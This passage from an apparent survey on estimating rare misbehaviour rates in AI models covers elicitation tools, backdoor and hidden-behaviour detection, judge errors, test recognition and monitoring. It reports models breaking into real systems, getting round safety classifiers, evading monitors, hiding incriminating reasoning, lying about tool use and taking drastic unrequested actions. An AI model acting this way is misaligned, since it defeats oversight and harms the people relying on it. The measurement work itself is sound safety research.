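4. A scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks a chosen principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The category's score is usually the average rating.

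Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of finding high-scoring categories. One uses reinforcement learning to improve the model that writes the categories but not the model that writes the queries, so the queries stay natural. The other keeps a pool of the queries that led to the worst answers and asks a strong language model what they have in common. It then tests queries from the category the model describes, from parts of that description and from random categories.

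They applied both methods to seven models and 12 principles. With the same number of queries, both found categories where the models behaved worse than in those found by random sampling. The second method usually improved faster, especially with few queries. Claude Sonnet 4 gave sexist answers to requests for funny names for women's courses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future. The combination of topic, language and format mattered, and a test that varied only the topic could have missed this.

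Rahn and colleagues recognise that a category's contribution to the overall rate of bad answers is its share of traffic multiplied by the rate within it, but the search optimises only how bad the answers are. Suppose category A makes up one query in ten million and leads to a bad answer half the time, while category B makes up one query in 1,000 and leads to a bad answer once in 1,000 tries. A would probably get the higher score, but B would cause 20 times as many bad answers. The search may also miss some routes by design. Rahn and colleagues wanted surprising failures, so they filtered out queries that asked directly for bad behaviour, and their results therefore can't show how often violations come from direct requests.

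### Rates from scenarios written to provoke

Some automated tools report a percentage that is easy to mistake for the rate in ordinary use. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model reads a description of a behaviour and invents scenarios to elicit it. A model then plays the user and any software tools until the target shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length. A judge scores the result from 1 to 10. The reported percentage, called the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

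Gupta and colleagues published results for 16 models and four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage under instruction. Each result came from three sets of 100 conversations. An elicitation rate of 20% means a fifth of these deliberate attempts to elicit the behaviour succeeded. If one in a million real conversations involved a comparable situation and the model responded the same way, the behaviour would occur in one conversation in five million.

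The elicitation rate also depends on the models that run the test. In one experiment, several models talked with a version of Claude instructed to become increasingly peppy. With most of them, its average score was about six points higher than ordinary Claude's, but with GPT-5 the gap was only one point. The scenarios' content also depended on which model wrote them. When Gupta and colleagues tested for political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models, while GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones.

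Nobody knows the true rates of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from copies instructed to behave oddly. It did so for nine of ten odd behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered copy. This supports using Bloom to compare models under the same settings, but not treating its elicitation rates as real-world rates.

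### Exaggerating what training changed

Another approach leaves the prompts alone and makes the model misbehave more often. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares a model before and after a stage of training, and exaggerates the difference at every token:

amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before).

Suppose a model can only comply or refuse, and training raises the log-odds of complying from −12 to −9. The probability of complying rises from about 6 in a million to 123 in a million. When α is 1, the amplified log-odds are −6, and the model complies about once in 400 tries.

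| Goodfire's test | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad: harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training stage: compliance with a harmful request | 20 | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Model with a planted trigger: its planted phrase, in response to prompts without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

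The OLMo test gave a useful early warning, because the model complied once in 100 tries by the end of the training stage. But the amplified rate was four times that rate, and Goodfire says the method is for detecting behaviours, not for measuring how common they are. Larger values of α exaggerate the difference more but eventually make the text incoherent.

Some of the increase in the Llama and OLMo tests may come from a sampling cut-off. Both tests discarded the least likely tokens, which together held up to 5% of the probability. If amplification lifted a harmful opening above the cut-off, the model could produce it for the first time.

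In the test with the planted trigger, the amplified model produced the phrase without the trigger. This helps an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, but it happened because the planted behaviour had leaked slightly into other contexts. In ordinary use, the phrase would mostly appear in response to the trigger. An explanation of the amplified examples could describe the leak accurately but include nothing about the trigger.

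*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden behaviours by trying to teach them. The method trains a small fraction of a model's weights on open examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already shows the behaviour in some hidden context tends to learn it more easily than one that doesn't. Ten prompt-based attacks failed to distinguish five models with planted behaviours from their harmless controls, but this method distinguished all five.

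They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a behaviour that the *WeirdChat* search had found, falsely claiming to have run code. Training 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found in this model, the figure was 0%.

If the fraction of weights is too small, no model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, they all do. One planted behaviour, leaving tasks unfinished, was hard to teach even to the model that had it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Even a clear positive result is evidence only that the behaviour exists somewhere, not of how often it occurs. The retrained model's responses also can't show how the behaviour usually happens, because they imitate examples that the auditor supplied.

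### Two routes to the same behaviour

In an invented example, an assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in one conversation in a million, either because it adopts a reckless persona or because it misreads the units in a table. The persona produces striking transcripts, and an investigator agent has learned to bring it out. The table below compares ordinary use with 100 examples from the investigator.

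| Route | Cases per billion ordinary conversations | Share of ordinary cases | Examples found by the investigator | Weight per example | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless persona | 20 | 2% | 95 | 0.021 | 2% |
| Misread units | 980 | 98% | 5 | 19.6 | 98% |

An attribution method applied to the investigator's examples would trace most of the behaviour to whatever produces the persona. Suppose the developer switches off that component, and this prevents 90% of the persona cases but none of the misreadings. Failures would fall by about 86% in the audit but by only 1.8% in ordinary use. Even if the explanation of the persona cases were correct, it would identify the wrong mechanism for the behaviour as a whole.

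Weighting by original probability corrects the proportions, as it does for examples from an altered model. Each persona case gets a weight of 0.02/0.95, or 0.021, and each misreading gets 0.98/0.05, or 19.6. The weighted examples give the correct estimate that switching off the component would prevent 1.8% of failures.

The corrected explanation depends almost entirely on five examples. If the investigator had supplied only 20 examples, there would have been a 36% chance that none was a misreading, in which case reweighting could not have helped.

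An auditor can calculate the weights when the prompt is fixed and the logits of both models are available. This is true of steered models, and also of Goodfire's amplified models, although a sampling cut-off could still exclude some responses. Weighting an investigator's examples is harder, because nobody knows how likely a particular prompt is in ordinary use.

Xun and colleagues suggest estimating this with a language model that simulates users, but the estimate then depends on how realistic the simulator is. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, and Transluce used the patterns to make the simulated users more realistic. Another option is to sort the examples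 into categories and estimate each category's share of real traffic. This needs only one estimate per category, but it can't correct the proportions within a category.

### Measuring typicality

Xun and colleagues built *PosteriorBench* to test how closely artificially obtained examples match those a model produces on its own. They had Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, write 50 million responses of at most 50 tokens to each of 20 short prompts from real users. They then searched these billion responses for seven simple behaviours, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. This gave them genuine examples to compare with the artificial ones, for behaviours with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

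Xun and colleagues chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour. For each one, a method had to build a sampler that showed the behaviour at least 10% of the time. They measured two kinds of error. The coverage error is large if the sampler rarely produces the kinds of response found among the genuine examples. The realism error is large if the sampler often produces responses that the original model would hardly ever write. Both errors are average log-ratios of probabilities and are zero for a perfect match.

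The table gives results for one task, in which the model swears while explaining an idiom. The original model does this about once in 18,000 tries.

| Sampler | Model runs needed to build it | Coverage error (capped at 50) | Realism error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on genuine examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Original model with the best of many written instructions | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
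| Steered model | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

By the same measures, the distortion in the two-route example would give a coverage error of 2.8 and a realism error of 3.5. A realism error of 25.2 means that the sampler's examples were typically about 90 billion times as likely under the sampler as among the genuine examples. This doesn't prove that they arose by a different mechanism, because differences in probability multiply over tokens. Over 50 tokens, a factor of 1.7 per token is enough to produce a ratio this large, and some of that could come from harmless differences in wording.

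Across the 21 tasks, no method was accurate while using little computation. Methods based on written instructions or steering improved little after about 100,000 model runs. Training on genuine examples matched them after about a million runs, but finding those examples by direct sampling takes the computation that auditors want to avoid. None of the more complex training methods from earlier research, including the twist functions of Zhao and colleagues, did clearly better than this simple approach. The benchmark gave every method only a yes-or-no label for each response, so it left out methods that need a graded score.

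Atypical examples also led to poor estimates of the rate. With the best of the written instructions, estimates were off by an average factor of roughly 20 to 90. The most accurate estimates, from models trained on genuine examples, were still off by a factor of three or four. Samplers that would have needed more responses than the test allowed mostly underestimated the rate.

Some changes that take little compute helped. Using a mixture of up to 16 instructions improved coverage without much effect on realism. Blending a sampler with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, reduced both errors for every method that Xun and colleagues tried it on. The methods that use little compute also produced atypical examples on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two behaviours that were more complicated than the main tasks, needed a language model as judge and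 allowed much longer responses.

When no genuine examples were available, the best way to choose among instructions was a version of the propensity bound. Every candidate bounds the same rate, so the one with the highest bound has the smallest realism error. In the two-route example, the bound from a perfect imitation of the misreadings alone would be only 0.02 below the true log-rate, while the bound from a perfect imitation of the persona cases alone would be 3.9 below it. The bound therefore favours the common route if at least one candidate produces it.

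## What can make a measured rate wrong?

All the methods for estimating a rate depend on a way of deciding which responses show the behaviour, and on test conditions that resemble real use. Taking more samples doesn't reduce errors in either.

### When false flags outnumber real cases

Suppose a behaviour occurs in one response in 100,000. The judge catches 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags one ordinary response in 1,000 (its false-positive rate). In a million responses, the results would be:

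| Type of response | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the behaviour | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary | 999,990 | 1,000 |

Counting flags gives a rate of about one in 1,000, which is 100 times too high, and only 0.9% of the flags are correct. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. If p is the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

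share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1−p)f).

When p is far below f, the probability that a flag is correct is roughly ps/f, so if the behaviour becomes ten times rarer, a flag is ten times less likely to be correct.

The usual measures of quality would not reveal the problem. This judge classifies 99.9% of responses correctly, and a judge that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% correctly. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by s − f, known as Youden's J, because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. But J barely changes when false positives, the errors that matter most here, become much rarer. Reducing the false-positive rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million would cut the false flags from 1,000 to one, but raise J only from 0.899 to 0.900.

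### Correcting the count

The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, starts from the fact that flags come from both kinds of response:

flag rate = s × rate + f × (1 − rate).

Solving for the rate gives

rate = (flag rate − f) / (s − f).

In the example, this gives (0.001009 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 0.00001, which is correct. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, and in practice the auditor has to estimate both.

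Suppose people label 10,000 ordinary responses to find out how often the judge wrongly flags them. On average, the judge would wrongly flag ten, but the count typically varies by about three. If it flags seven, the corrected rate is 34 times too high. If it flags 13, the corrected rate is negative, which auditors usually report as zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the judge's error rates. For a rare behaviour, their formula for the variance is approximately

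(flag rate/n + f/m) / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of responses the judge has graded and m is the number of ordinary responses that people have labelled. Even with unlimited grading by the judge, a relative error of 10% would take about 1.2 billion human labels. If people could label that many responses, they wouldn't need the judge, because labelling 10 million at random would give the same precision.

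Real judges can have much higher false-positive rates than one in 1,000. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it caught 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged three of the other 94 (3.2%). At that false-positive rate, the correction turns any flag rate below 3.2% into zero. Three errors in 94 are also compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That accuracy may be adequate for measuring common outcomes, but it would be useless for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

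Comparisons between two models can also go wrong because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on just one model's answers could then produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

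The same shortcut could badly distort a comparison of rare behaviours. Suppose two models both misbehave once in 100,000 responses, but the second discusses dangerous topics at more length when it refuses, so the judge wrongly flags 1.2 in 1,000 of its ordinary responses, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the first model's. Correcting both models' results with the first model's false-positive rate would make the second seem to misbehave 23 times as often as the first.

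### Rechecking flags

A common solution is staged review, in which a judge that is cheap to run screens every response, and people or a stronger judge recheck the responses it flags. In the example, people would read 1,009 responses instead of a million and confirm nine. This removes the false flags, but the tenth case remains among the 998,991 responses that nobody rechecked, so the confirmed cases give only a minimum rate.

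Reading a random sample of the unflagged responses puts only a loose limit on how many cases were missed. If people read 10,000 and find none, the 95% upper bound is still about 300 missed cases per million, compared with the nine already found.

The auditor could instead divide the number of confirmed cases by the judge's sensitivity, which gives the correct total of ten. But measuring sensitivity requires known cases, which may not be typical. In the previous section's medical example, 95% of the investigator's cases involved a reckless persona, but 98% of the cases in ordinary use involved misread units. If a judge caught every persona case and only a tenth of the misreadings, its sensitivity would be 95.5% on the investigator's cases and 11.8% in ordinary use. Correcting the ordinary-use rate with the investigator's figure would then give about an eighth of the true rate.

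Automated review can miss many problems. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic quality check for an assistant that takes food and drink orders with people who read the full conversations. In 100 conversations, people found 23 separate defects, but the check flagged none of the conversations. The correction scales up the number of flags, so when there are no flags, the corrected rate is still zero.

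The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the final pass-or-fail check ignored these notes and depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. The judge was also better at detecting errors visible in a single reply than errors that depended on earlier turns, such as losing track of what the customer had ordered. These defects were fairly common, so the study is evidence about missed cases, not about low rates.

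Anthropic used staged review on a much larger scale in 2026, after finding that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

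Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but it can't show how many incidents of an unfamiliar kind the scan would miss. A judge can also be least sensitive to the cases that matter most. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident that most worried the company. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to judge that no real harm was taking place.

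### One false flag with a large weight

False flags can make the measured rate wrong even when importance sampling makes real cases common among the samples, because a false flag can carry far more weight than a real case.

Suppose the true rate is one in a million, and an auditor takes 1,000 responses from an altered model that misbehaves half the time. In the best case, each of the 500 harmful responses has a weight of 0.000002, and adding these weights and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate. The weights of all 1,000 responses should average about 1, so the 500 harmless responses must have an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of these as harmful, the estimate rises by about 2/1,000, or 0.002, which is about 2,000 times the true rate.

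If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, about 39% of audits will include at least one such mistake, and the rest will give roughly the right answer. Repeated audits may therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands, even though the sampling works perfectly.

Splitting has the same weakness. In the earlier Weighted Ensemble example, each unpromising partial response had a weight of about 0.002 after the first round of copying. One false flag on a response that kept this weight would contribute about 200 times as much to the measured rate as all 50 real cases combined.

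These errors are easier to fix than false flags in direct sampling, because people can recheck the flagged responses with the largest weights first. A real case that the judge misses is harder to find, because it isn't among the flagged responses. If it has a large weight, the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that a judge can't detect.

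### Models that recognise tests

Even if the judge makes no errors, the measured rate can be wrong because the model may behave differently in tests than in deployment. Suppose a model recognises 99% of an auditor's tests as tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves at its deployment rate in the rest. The measured rate will be a hundredth of the true one, and taking more samples will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

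Models can often recognise tests when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every type of conventional test, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. When not asked, it mentioned being tested in its reasoning much less often, in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses to alignment tests and 0.018% of responses to real users.

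More realistic tests can change which kinds of misbehaviour appear. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and the software tools. To make an audit more realistic, the auditor writes several versions of each message or tool result and revises them using criticism from a copy of the model under test. That copy then chooses the most realistic version.

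Ahlqvist and colleagues then showed each tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

| Model | Ordinary audit chosen | Refined audit chosen | Effect of refinement on misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
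| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in ordinary audits had mostly been drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The refined audits left out the extreme situations that led to these actions. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. The refined audits were also longer and subtler, and they followed the auditors' instructions less closely. The changes in score therefore don't isolate the effect of recognising a test. Even the refined audits were easy to tell from real use.

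Believing that a situation is a test could also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. When Anthropic later recreated one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

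### Predicted and observed rates

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid artificial tests by replaying real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the new model's release, the same judge counted them in its real conversations.

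The table compares some of the predictions for GPT-5.4 with the observed rates, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
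| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers fixed these predictions after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its rates. The prediction for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, the predictions were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. But replay beat that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

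To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. This removed any difference in what users were asking, but the largest errors remained. With a perfect copy of the real software environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the errors came mainly from generating the replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected.

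Tools make replay harder, because a new model may take actions whose results nobody recorded. Letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate test on coding tasks inside OpenAI, another language model simulated the tools' responses. When this simulator had only basic information, a model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

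Agreement between predicted and observed rates doesn't show that either is correct, because the same judge produced both. Suppose the true predicted rate is 1 per 100,000 and the true observed rate is 5, but the judge wrongly flags 5 more per 100,000 in each case. The measured rates would be 6 and 10, so a fivefold error in the prediction would look like a 1.7-fold error.

The replays also generated only one reply per conversation and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. For failures too rare to appear in the replays, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and reweighting the results. This could still miss failures that arise only when a new model has abilities or tools that were not used in the old conversations.

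Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so the team also tried the public WildChat collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, so it may work less well for other companies' products.

### Rates from monitoring

Developers also measure rare behaviour by monitoring models in use. Anthropic reports that during internal use, Claude Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or occasionally to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure includes only the attempts that monitoring detected. It is also a rate per completion, and the rate per task can be higher. If a long task involved 200 completions and each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of an attempt, about 2% of such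 tasks would include at least one.

A fall in the number of flags can mean that the model behaves better or that the judge catches less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. If the monitors caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve with no change in behaviour. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is better aligned, so weaker detection probably isn't the whole explanation.

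### What a reported rate should state

A rate is hard to interpret or compare without the details of how the auditor measured it. The following invented report is for an assistant that sometimes recommends dangerous doses of medicine:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Recommending more than the maximum dose on the medicine's label |
| Inputs | 2 million questions drawn at random from last month's conversations, excluding any with attached files |
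| Sampling settings | One reply per question at temperature 1, with the product's usual instructions and search tool |
| Judge | A language model flagged 2,024 replies, and doctors confirmed 24. The model had caught 90 of 100 known cases |
| Method | Direct sampling, corrected for missed cases |
| Rate and uncertainty | 13 per million replies, with a 95% interval of 8 to 20 if the known cases are typical |

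A report that uses importance sampling should also state how much of the estimate comes from the responses with the largest weights and whether anyone rechecked them. A report that extrapolates should give the size of the test and how far beyond it the forecast goes. A comparison between models should give the judge's error rates for each model, as Fiedler recommends.

A measured rate can also depend on when the data were collected. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes to the instructions that OpenAI gave the model, so a report should give the version of those instructions as well as the dates.
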